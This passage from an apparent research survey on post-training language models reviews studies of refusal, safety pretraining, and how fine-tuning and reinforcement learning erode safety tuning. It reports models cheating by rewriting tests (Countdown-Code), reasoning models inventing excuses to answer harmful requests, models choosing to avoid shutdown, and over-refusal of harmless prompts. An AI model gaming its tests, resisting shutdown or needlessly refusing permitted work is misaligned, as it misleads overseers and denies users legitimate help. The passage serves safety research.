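|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

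Chat quality depended on both the prompts and the reward, while mathematics performance improved by about the same amount in every run. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from human preferences. The gain came mainly from a drop in reasoning errors, from 26.6% of MATH-500 problems to about 20%.

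Another possible explanation is that Qwen3 could already solve these problems and almost any reasonable training makes it do so more reliably. The study has no run with random rewards to rule this out, and its results on another model family make it more plausible. Starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the four runs ended between 42.6 and 47.8 on MATH-500, compared with 43.6 before training. Training on chat prompts still raised that model's AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 35.1, so the chat result transferred to Llama much better than the mathematics result. But the team used the instruct version because the Llama base model did not follow instructions reliably, so the Qwen3 and Llama starting models differ in both family and amount of earlier post-training.

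The Qwen results also show that SFT isn't always necessary first. SFT on 5,000 UltraChat conversations lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval score to 2.6 and its MATH-500 score to 46.2. Unlike DPO on a fixed set of pairs, reinforcement learning scores whatever the model writes, so it can penalise a rambling reply directly. The share of the model's Arena-Hard responses that hit the token limit fell from 25.6% to 3.2% after training on mathematics with the checker, which probably explains part of the large rise in its chat score.

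Win rates also depend heavily on the judge. The chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score was 61.2 with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as judge and 21.9 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both judges scored three of the same models and ranked them in nearly the same order, but researchers can't compare win rates between papers that use different judges.

### Does the ranking of methods survive a new starting model?

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods on four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct and found that the ranking reversed. Each model trained on GSM8K problems, using pairs made from its own answers. These are the GSM8K scores:

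| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO was the worst of these methods on the three smaller models and the best on the largest, which had 7 billion parameters. The runs on the largest model used LoRA, while the main runs at smaller sizes used full fine-tuning. This difference probably does not explain the reversal, because LoRA and full fine-tuning gave nearly the same scores at 3 billion parameters.

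The reversal may be due more to the settings and the scoring than to model size. Li ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. With β = 0.1, the preferred response reaches the required margin only when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β = 5, which makes its typical token 148 times as likely. With β = 2 and the same γ, the typical token only has to be 1.3 times as likely. At β = 0.1, the loss therefore keeps pushing hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

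The scoring program also required a fixed answer format. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7 under this rule and 62.9 when the program accepted other formats. At 7 billion parameters, the more lenient rule raised SFT's score by 3.9 points and lowered SimPO's by 4.9, which reduced SimPO's lead over SFT from 9.4 points to about 0.6.

Li also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 DPO variants, using five seeds each. No variant was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO on average, but its p-value was 0.013 and the corrected threshold was 0.0026, so the test was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

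Gorbatovski and colleagues compare the methods more fairly because they tuned each one, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates. They divide the methods into two groups. Pairwise methods, such as DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, have comparison terms that depend only on the gap between the two responses. Pointwise methods separately make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. On Llama 3.1 8B, the four pairwise methods scored between 19.0 and 21.5 on Arena-Hard, and the four pointwise methods scored between 13.5 and 17.3. The same division appeared on Mistral 7B, but the two groups were nearly level on Llama 3.2 3B.

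The ranking of the pairwise methods depended on the starting model. ORPO was best overall on Llama 3.1 8B, while IPO led on AlpacaEval 2 and SimPO on Arena-Hard when the starting model was Mistral. Rankings in the results from Meng and colleagues also vary by model, although SimPO led on AlpacaEval 2 in all four of their setups. IPO, for example, came last of nine methods on Mistral-7B-Instruct and fourth on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A new pairwise method that beats DPO by two points on one checkpoint could easily lose to it on the next, even with careful tuning of both methods.

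## How safety tuning in the starting model affects research

Most instruct models have had safety tuning, which trains them to decline harmful requests. Models trained further from them inherit this tendency to refuse. Refusals can end up in new training data, leave reinforcement learning with fewer useful answers to learn from, and make it hard to tell what effect a new method had. Starting from a base model avoids only part of this, because base models refuse some requests too.

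### Refusal in base and instruct models

Base models refuse some harmful requests, though many researchers used to assume that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. They counted replies that opened with a typical refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless requests.

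LLaMA 1's results suggest that a base model can refuse harmful requests even if no ChatGPT replies have leaked into its pre-training text. Its web data dates from before ChatGPT's release, but it still refused about half the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising ones from its chat version. In a follow-up check, Pythia 12B, whose training data is public, refused 13%. Readers of the post pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pre-training data, and that Qwen's base models had probably seen instruction data. Leaked chatbot text, filtering and instruction data may all raise the refusal rate.

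These percentages depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia refused every harmful request once the prompt described a helpful, polite assistant, although often by claiming not to understand. A base model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily complied, since it may repeat the request or write nonsense.

Safety tuning can also make a model refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "Where can I shoot a good photo?" XSTest, a test set from 2023, has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, measured the percentage of each kind of request that four widely used instruct models complied with.

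| Model | Harmful requests (AdvBench) | Harmful requests (MaliciousInstruct) | Harmless requests (XSTest) | Harmless requests (OKTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 3 | 4 | 76 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7 | 4 | 85 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13 | 25 | 93 | 88 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 69 | 78 | 96 | 84 |

Models labelled "instruct" have had very different amounts of safety tuning. Mistral's model complied with most of the harmful requests, while Gemma refused about a quarter of the harmless ones.

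Newer models do much better on XSTest. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on it in August 2026, and they refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the prompts. XSTest barely distinguishes such models now, though newer tests of the same kind still can.

Refusals are also uncommon in ordinary use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares three open-weight models on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Beam refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and gpt-oss-120b 4.3%. Some of the prompts may have been harmful, so some of these refusals may have been appropriate.

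### Refusals in self-generated data

In self-training, and in the instruct setup that Meng and colleagues used for SimPO, the model writes its own training responses. At gpt-oss-120b's refusal rate, 10,000 responses to prompts like WildChat's would include about 430 refusals. A program that checks for correct answers, as in mathematics, discards these refusals, but a vote or a judging model may keep them.

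Kim and Kim show that training a base model on a few hundred refusals can make it refuse many safe requests. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, each of the latter answered with a refusal and the reason for it. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with only 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests, but it also complied with only 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, refusing, for example, to explain how to blow up a balloon.

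The stock refusal sentence caused much of the refusal of safe prompts. When Kim and Kim deleted it and kept only the reason, Llama complied with 71% of the safe prompts and only 2% of the AdvBench requests, but harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6%. With the refusal sentence alone, compliance with the safe prompts fell from 48% with 256 examples to 16% with 2,048.

Models seem to associate refusal sentences with individual words. In a further experiment, Kim and Kim targeted refusal sentences at one keyword at a time. When the keyword was "stealing", Mistral-7B's compliance with questions about stealing fell from 68% to 40%, while its compliance with questions about "killing" barely changed. A refusal that ends up in self-generated data could therefore spread to harmless requests with similar wording.

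The effect is probably smaller in normal training sets. Refusals made up a fifth of Kim and Kim's data, while safety prompts made up about 4% of the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think. The experiment also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure the effect of refusals in preference pairs.

With preference pairs, the effect depends on the judge. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request half the time. If it writes five responses, there is a 94% chance that they include both a refusal and an answer. DPO then makes refusing more likely if the judge ranks a refusal first and an answer last, and less likely if the judge ranks them the other way round. A group can therefore change its model's safety behaviour in an experiment meant to be about helpfulness. Counting the refusals among the preferred and rejected responses before training would reveal this.

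### A narrower range of answers

Suppose a group wants to train a model to explain how to repair security flaws, and the model refuses such questions 90% of the time. If GRPO samples eight answers per question, all eight will be refusals for about 43% of the questions. If the model refuses 99% of the time, that share rises to about 92%, which leaves very few helpful answers to reinforce.

Safety tuning may also narrow a model's answers to questions it doesn't refuse, but this is harder to show. Aphale and Liu found that long SFT on programming problems could leave a model with less to gain from reinforcement learning, and Kang and colleagues found similar effects in mathematics. Neither study isolated the effect of safety examples, so the cause may be too much SFT of any kind.

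Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) report a related clue in *Countdown-Code*, a study of cheating. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that went through SFT before reinforcement learning nearly always cheated in the same way, by rewriting the test. They describe this as a collapse onto one strategy. The evidence is mixed, because the model cheated in 96% of its answers when it always chose the most likely token but in 85% when it sampled more freely, and a fully collapsed model's rate would hardly change. The comparison model, which had skipped SFT, was also smaller, so SFT wasn't the only difference between them.

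Researchers could test this directly by training one base model twice on the same SFT data, with and without the safety examples, and comparing pass@k on mathematics and code. Olmo 3's public data makes this possible. Removing the safety examples also shrinks the training set, so they should be replaced with ordinary examples.

### Earlier training that outsiders can't inspect

Kim and Kim started from base models to reduce interference from earlier instruction tuning. They found that Gemma-2-9B-it, as released, complied with 3% of AdvBench's harmful requests, while Mistral's instruct model complied with 69%. If a group applied a new safety method to Gemma and then measured 2%, nearly all of the model's safety would come from Google's training. The same method could lower compliance much further on Mistral's model, so researchers could reach opposite conclusions about the method depending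 on which model they started from.

Hidden training data can also contain examples of bad behaviour, and Khalifa and colleagues tested how few of them a model needs to learn it. In their task, a version of the Countdown number game, the model edits two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. The model is supposed to find an expression that reaches the target, but it can cheat by changing the target or making the test accept anything. The training reward depended only on whether the test passed, while a separate check, hidden from the model, recorded whether the solution was right.

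They first ran GRPO on eight released models as they were. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. The other six got better at the real task despite the flawed reward: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The team then fine-tuned models on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do. That left 15,599 examples, of which about 1.2% (fewer than 200) were cheats that o4-mini had produced without being asked. After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. But during reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B began to cheat, reaching rates of 80 to 90%, and their honest performance got worse.

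Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct didn't cheat even after this SFT, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B cheated less than 20% of the time. But Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's cheating rate reached about 80% in another experiment, where cheats made up 5% or more of a 2,000-example set, so its resistance depended on how much cheating was in the training data. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that size, architecture and pre-training all matter. The experiment can't separate their effects, partly because the larger models were trained with LoRA and most of the smaller ones with full fine-tuning.

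Some of the cheating carried over to other tasks. On the programming test HumanEval, a language model judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, such as those that simply returned the expected values. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share judged to be cheats rose from 4% before training to 41% after reinforcement learning.

Removing the cheats before SFT kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. The model solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any remedy the team tried. Penalising detected cheats also worked well. Telling the model not to touch the test reduced cheating but badly damaged its honest performance.

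SFT left almost no visible trace, which is a concern for researchers who download an instruct model. Every model would have passed a test for cheating before reinforcement learning. A group that fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and then saw it cheat might blame its own SFT data, although the model learns to cheat without that data. The group could discover the mistake only by also running reinforcement learning on the original model.

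### Safety measures in pre-training

Base models also reflect choices about safety. The usual filters remove some harmful text before pre-training, and a few developers go much further.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model. A classifier scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). Another model rewrote harmful passages to include an explanation of the dangers, and turned the worst ones into ethics lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses. The team also inserted a warning marker into unsafe text, so that software could later steer the model away from continuations likely to contain the marker.

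SafeLM completed 11% of harmful prompts right after pre-training, compared with 44% for an ordinary base model. After the same instruction and safety tuning, both models complied with almost none. Fine-tuning them on harmless mathematics problems brought the difference back. Two instruct models with identical refusal rates can therefore have very different base models.

Removing harmful text was not enough. Maini and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests after that mathematics training:

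| Pre-training text | Harmful compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| With rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| With refusals added | 25.1 |
| With ethics lessons added | 20.0 |

With the warning markers added, the rate fell to about 8%. Maini and colleagues think a model trained only on safe text never learns how to respond to anything else.

It is less clear whether SafeLM refuses too much. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. But *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives examples of SafeLM refusing to write about a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style and to design an advertisement for nappies. Two examples don't establish a rate, but they show that a model can learn to refuse too readily from pre-training as well as fine-tuning.

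The timing of these additions also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared adding the same kinds of text from the start of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it and after 60%. Before the later starts, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary sampling, the two later starts produced the safest base models, and training only on safe text throughout produced the least safe. Adding the text from the start worked best when software used the warning marker to steer the output. Starting earlier also meant adding more safety text in total, so the study can't fully separate the effects of timing and quantity.

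O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had much more success with plain filtering, but they were trying to remove knowledge rather than change behaviour. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing biology documents that could help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter used a keyword list and removed 8 to 9% of documents.

To measure how much the filtered models still knew, the researchers used multiple-choice questions about this kind of biology. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not affect their general knowledge. Further training on about 300 million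 tokens of relevant biology text did not restore the missing knowledge, whereas safeguards added after pre-training failed after much less training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, as it would with a search tool. Adding a safeguard after pre-training helped, but no combination of filtering and safeguards withstood every attack.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a hypothesis that fits both their results and those of Maini and colleagues. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove. A tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model may need examples of harm to learn to avoid it.

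Some developers of leading models have also mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pre-training data. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of them gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Researchers who compare such models need to distinguish refusal from lack of knowledge, where a model attempts to answer a dangerous request but gets it wrong, because further training could affect the two very differently.

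### Text about AI in pre-training

A base model also learns from what people write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in this material. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

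The team then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and offered it two actions. The misaligned action would serve the AI's own ends, for example by avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in only the first of the two sets of questions. The table shows the percentage of times each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Pre-training text | Questions covered by the documents | Other questions |
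|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Random choice would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may reflect weak preferences as much as a leaning towards bad behaviour. The effect of the well-behaved examples is much harder to dismiss, especially because it extended to questions the documents didn't cover.

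The effect also persisted after post-training. All four models went through the same SFT and DPO, based on the Olmo 3 recipe. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, while the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one at this stage, so a base model's behaviour does not always predict its behaviour after post-training.

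Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of training. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that a late start was not enough. They inserted short first-person comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the documents used to train a 3-billion-parameter model. Adding the comments from the start of pre-training changed which values the model put first and led to better choices in new moral dilemmas. Adding them only at the end had neither effect, although it protected just as well against attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

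Several differences between the two methods may explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues' documents show an AI facing a choice and taking the right action, which is close to what their test measures. Minder and colleagues trained on comments about ordinary web pages, and the dilemmas they used for testing were less similar to the training text. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefits shrank when post-training didn't match the character the model had learned earlier.

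Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models of modest size, so they provide little evidence about how a large model behaves as an agent. But they show that two base models can respond differently to identical SFT and DPO because of the text they were trained on, which most developers never disclose.

### Choosing a starting model for safety research

A base model is better than an instruct model for finding out what produces a behaviour, because the researcher adds all the dedicated safety training and can leave out one part at a time, as Kim and Kim did with the refusal sentence. With an instruct model, the refusals the developer had already trained in would have made their result harder to interpret.

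Safety tuning done by researchers, however, may not resemble the commercial kind. Kim and Kim's version of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of XSTest's safe prompts, while Meta's instruct version complied with 85%. The first model has far more excessive refusals to correct, so a remedy that works on it may do little for a model that people actually use.

An instruct model suits research on existing safeguards, such as whether they survive when a company fine-tunes the model on its own documents. It follows instructions reliably, and its refusals come from the same kind of training as the refusals users encounter. The results apply to that checkpoint, and the researcher usually can't tell which part of the earlier training produced them.

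Olmo 3 is a middle option between the two, since researchers can start before or after any training stage and inspect the safety data used in each. For questions about pre-training, Tice et al., O'Brien et al. and Minder et al. have each released models that differ in one controlled respect. Training one of Tice et al.'s models took about 20,000 H100 hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour, so few university groups could afford to train their own set.

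Researchers who claim that a training method makes models safer in general should test it on both base and instruct models. They should also run the same training without the safety component, and measure refusals of harmful and harmless requests before and after training. A method that works only on instruct models may just be strengthening refusals that the developer had already trained into them.

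### Safeguards before release

A base model trained on mathematics and then released may have no safety tuning. OpenEuroLLM warns that Prelude 9B is neither instruction-tuned nor safety-aligned, and Arcee AI gives a similar warning for Trinity-Large-Base. Reinforcement learning for correct answers doesn't add safety tuning. A model derived from an instruct model needs checking too, because later training can weaken its refusals.

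*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) shows how much a model's safety can depend on its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and on external filters. The report's cybersecurity model, derived from Llama 3.1 8B, handled 54.25% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench safely when it had no system prompt. It handled 98.25% safely when the system prompt contained safety instructions and a separate model, Llama Guard, filtered both requests and replies.

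These outer layers protect a hosted service, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without either. Before publishing weights, a group should therefore:

- add safety examples to the post-training data, with harmless requests that sound harmful alongside the harmful ones
- test the bare model, without a system prompt or filter, on both kinds of request, and compare it with its starting model
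- check imitation data for cheats as well as for wrong answers
- test for dangerous knowledge separately from refusal, if the training covered a field such as biology or cybersecurity
- state in the model card which safety training the model has had, and which filter and system prompt the group recommends

If the tests show that the model gives serious help with dangerous tasks, the group can still publish its code and results but withhold the weights, which it can't recall once other people have copied them.

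## What further training does to safety tuning

Training a safety-tuned model on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can make it answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported this for ordinary fine-tuning of chat models. Later studies of reasoning training found that SFT on another model's reasoning usually damages safety tuning much more than reinforcement learning does.

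### Why harmless data can weaken refusal

SFT on mathematics can make a model refuse harmful requests less often, because the weights it changes to improve worked solutions also produce refusals. The training data contain no harmful requests, so the loss doesn't rise when refusals become rarer, and training doesn't correct the change. Every example also shows the model doing what the user asked, which may strengthen a general tendency to comply.

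When a model refuses a request, its internal activations tend to shift in a characteristic direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) located this direction in three models at several points during ten epochs of instruction tuning and compared it with the original. The direction drifted throughout, most sharply in the first epoch and strongly in the layers near the output. The paper suggests, but doesn't prove, that this drift weakens safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers sometimes rises to its plateau after only 100 training examples.

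Training fewer weights doesn't reliably prevent the loss of safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K's grade-school math problems, and both models became substantially less safe.

### Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and to models trained further from it. The original model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the prompts. s1.1-32B, trained with SFT on about 1,000 reasoning traces, gave harmful answers to 60.4%, and LIMO, trained on a different set of traces, to 29.5%.

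Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found even larger changes on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful prompts. Fewer than 5% of the original models' answers were harmful, compared with 60 to 95% after reasoning training. They used a strict threshold, counting a mostly unhelpful answer as harmful if it contained one useful detail. Some comparisons are also not strictly before and after. DeepSeek trained its 7-billion-parameter distilled model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had no dedicated safety tuning. The s1.1 models are better evidence because they start from Qwen2.5's instruct versions. The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model gave harmful answers to 80.2% of the prompts.

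These models could still recognise harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the prompts, they labelled 95 to 99% as unsafe. But in their reasoning they often invented an excuse for the user, such as a professional reason for asking, and then complied. These excuses accompanied 20 to 60% of the harmful answers, so they explain only part of the loss of safety.

Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses mattered by stopping the model after each excuse and regenerating that sentence until it contained none. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered a measure of the request's perceived harmfulness by 2.9. The replacements changed both measures by 0.2 or less. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) also argues that forgetting alone doesn't explain why models became more responsive to malicious requests after fine-tuning on GSM8K with worked reasoning.

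### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) report that RLVR preserves safety. They tested Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful prompts before and after training. On average, the rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 points across six RLVR runs and rose by 24.8 points across two SFT models. The table shows their results on BeaverTails, which supplied 1,000 of the 1,418 prompts, next to scores on MATH-500. All figures are percentages, and a dash marks a score the paper doesn't clearly report.

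| Starting model | Further training | Harmful answers, before → after | MATH-500, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 | 81.6 → 91.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 | 81.6 → 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.9 → 15.7 | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.3 → 17.1 | 77.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code | 14.3 → 14.9 | – |
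| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR, mathematics | 26.1 → 28.2 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 → 52.6 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 → 38.0 | – |

On BeaverTails, the average rate of harmful answers fell only because of the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that gave harmful answers to most of the prompts before this training. The rate rose in the other four runs, mostly by small amounts, but the 5.8-point rise for the 32-billion-parameter model is nearly four standard errors.

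The comparison with SFT is also uneven because RLVR barely improved the instruct models at mathematics, while both SFT models improved greatly. A model that hardly changes has little opportunity to lose its refusals. However, the size of the improvement doesn't determine how much safety a model loses, since OpenThinker gained slightly more on MATH-500 than s1.1 but lost much less safety.

Cho and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They treat each response as following one of several lines of reasoning. Line r leads to a correct answer with probability g(r) and to a safe one with probability s(r). Training with a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each line by w(r) = e^(g(r)/β) and rescales, so the change in safety is

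E\*[s] − E_ref[s] = Cov(s, w) / E_ref[w]

Here E\* is the average after training, and E_ref and the covariance are computed under the reference model. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses succeed and the rest fail. With β = 0.5, training raises the share that succeed to about 65%. If successful and failed responses are each safe 90% of the time, safety stays at 90%. If successful responses are safe 70% of the time and failed ones are always safe, safety falls from 94% to about 81%.

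The result treats each prompt separately, so it predicts no change on a harmful request that earns no reward. But real models use the same weights for every prompt, and the KL penalty applies only to the training prompts. The argument therefore leaves out the main way training on mathematics could weaken refusals.

Other experiments contradict the claim that RLVR generally preserves safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested the Absolute Zero models, which write their own programming tasks. All the versions tested, built on 7- and 14-billion-parameter general and coding Qwen2.5 models, became less safe on the benchmarks HarmBench and SALAD-Bench. When the team repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter models, safety on HarmBench trended downward over 200 steps. These models had less safety tuning to lose than instruct models, and tasks a model invents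 may affect it differently from a fixed set of problems.

Yong and Bach list two of their unsafe models as trained only with reinforcement learning, but the two are weaker evidence of its effect on safety than that label suggests. One, NVIDIA's Nemotron model, had already been through SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Yong and Bach give the starting point of the other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, only as Qwen3, which Alibaba released at that size in both base and post-trained versions.

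Safety can also improve during RLVR, as it did in Olmo 3's long final run, although a language model scored some of that run's responses and may have rewarded sensible refusals. RLVR seems to do less damage to safety tuning than SFT on another model's reasoning does, but researchers can't assume that it does none.

### What the model read last

The text used at the end of a base model's pre-training can affect how much refusal the model loses later. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took an early checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B and trained six copies on 500 million more tokens, with a different kind of text for each. They then gave all six the same SFT, which included refusal examples, and the same DPO on UltraFeedback.

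The copies refused about equally often after SFT, so a safety test before DPO would not have revealed the difference between them. DPO then reduced refusal of harmful requests by an average of 32.2 points in the copy whose pre-training ended with web text, and by 24.0 points in the copy whose pre-training ended with safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them). The protection appeared only when the safety text came last, and it almost disappeared when that text was a tiny share of all pre-training.

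Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, rewarding the model for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the one last trained on web text lost far more of its refusals. The training included a KL penalty, so RLVR on a harmless task can erode refusals even with one. But the main model was trained on only about 50 billion tokens, so its refusals may have been unusually fragile.

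### The safety tax

Safety tuning after reasoning training can restore a model's refusals but may weaken its reasoning, a loss that Huang, Hu and colleagues call the safety tax. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B for five epochs on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals, using two datasets. The reasoning before each refusal is the same short sentence in one dataset, DirectRefusal, and is long and varied in the other, SafeChain.

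| Version | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Training on DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before any reasoning training. The 1,000 one-sentence examples may have taught it to cut its reasoning short on every question. If so, much of the loss comes from short reasoning and not from refusal itself. Training the same model on short answers to harmless questions would test this.

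SafeChain preserved more reasoning ability but was less effective at restoring safety. On LIMO, it lowered the GPQA score from 49.5 to 41.4 without reducing harmful answers. On DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model, it lowered the GPQA score by only one point and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A related DeepSeek model had generated SafeChain's reasoning, so Huang, Hu and colleagues suspect that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own output. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) develops this idea by making the safety data more like what the model would generate.

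Several later methods limit how the weights can change. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that LoRA adapters trained on refusals, even at rank 1, made models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept reasoning scores close to the original. The paper's explanation is that refusal needs only a simple change to the weights, while reasoning depends on many changes. Both this result and the finding that LoRA training on mathematics problems weakens refusal are consistent with that explanation. If it is right, a small adapter could add or remove refusals without disturbing much else.

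*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) restricts the updates more directly. If K contains the inputs that a layer receives on general tasks and Δ is the change to the layer's weights W, the method requires ΔK = 0. This means (W + Δ)K = WK, so the layer's output on those inputs doesn't change. The guarantee covers only the kinds of input represented in K.

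### Comparing the remedies

**Mixing in safety examples** worked well in a small experiment. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after adding 50 examples from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 harmful requests with reasoned responses. Harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on MATH-500 or GPQA. In a Llama model trained on the same mixture, they fell from 81.7% to 8.1%. In about 37% of the Qwen model's safe responses, the reasoning still excused the request, so the added examples mainly made the model less likely to comply after excusing a request.

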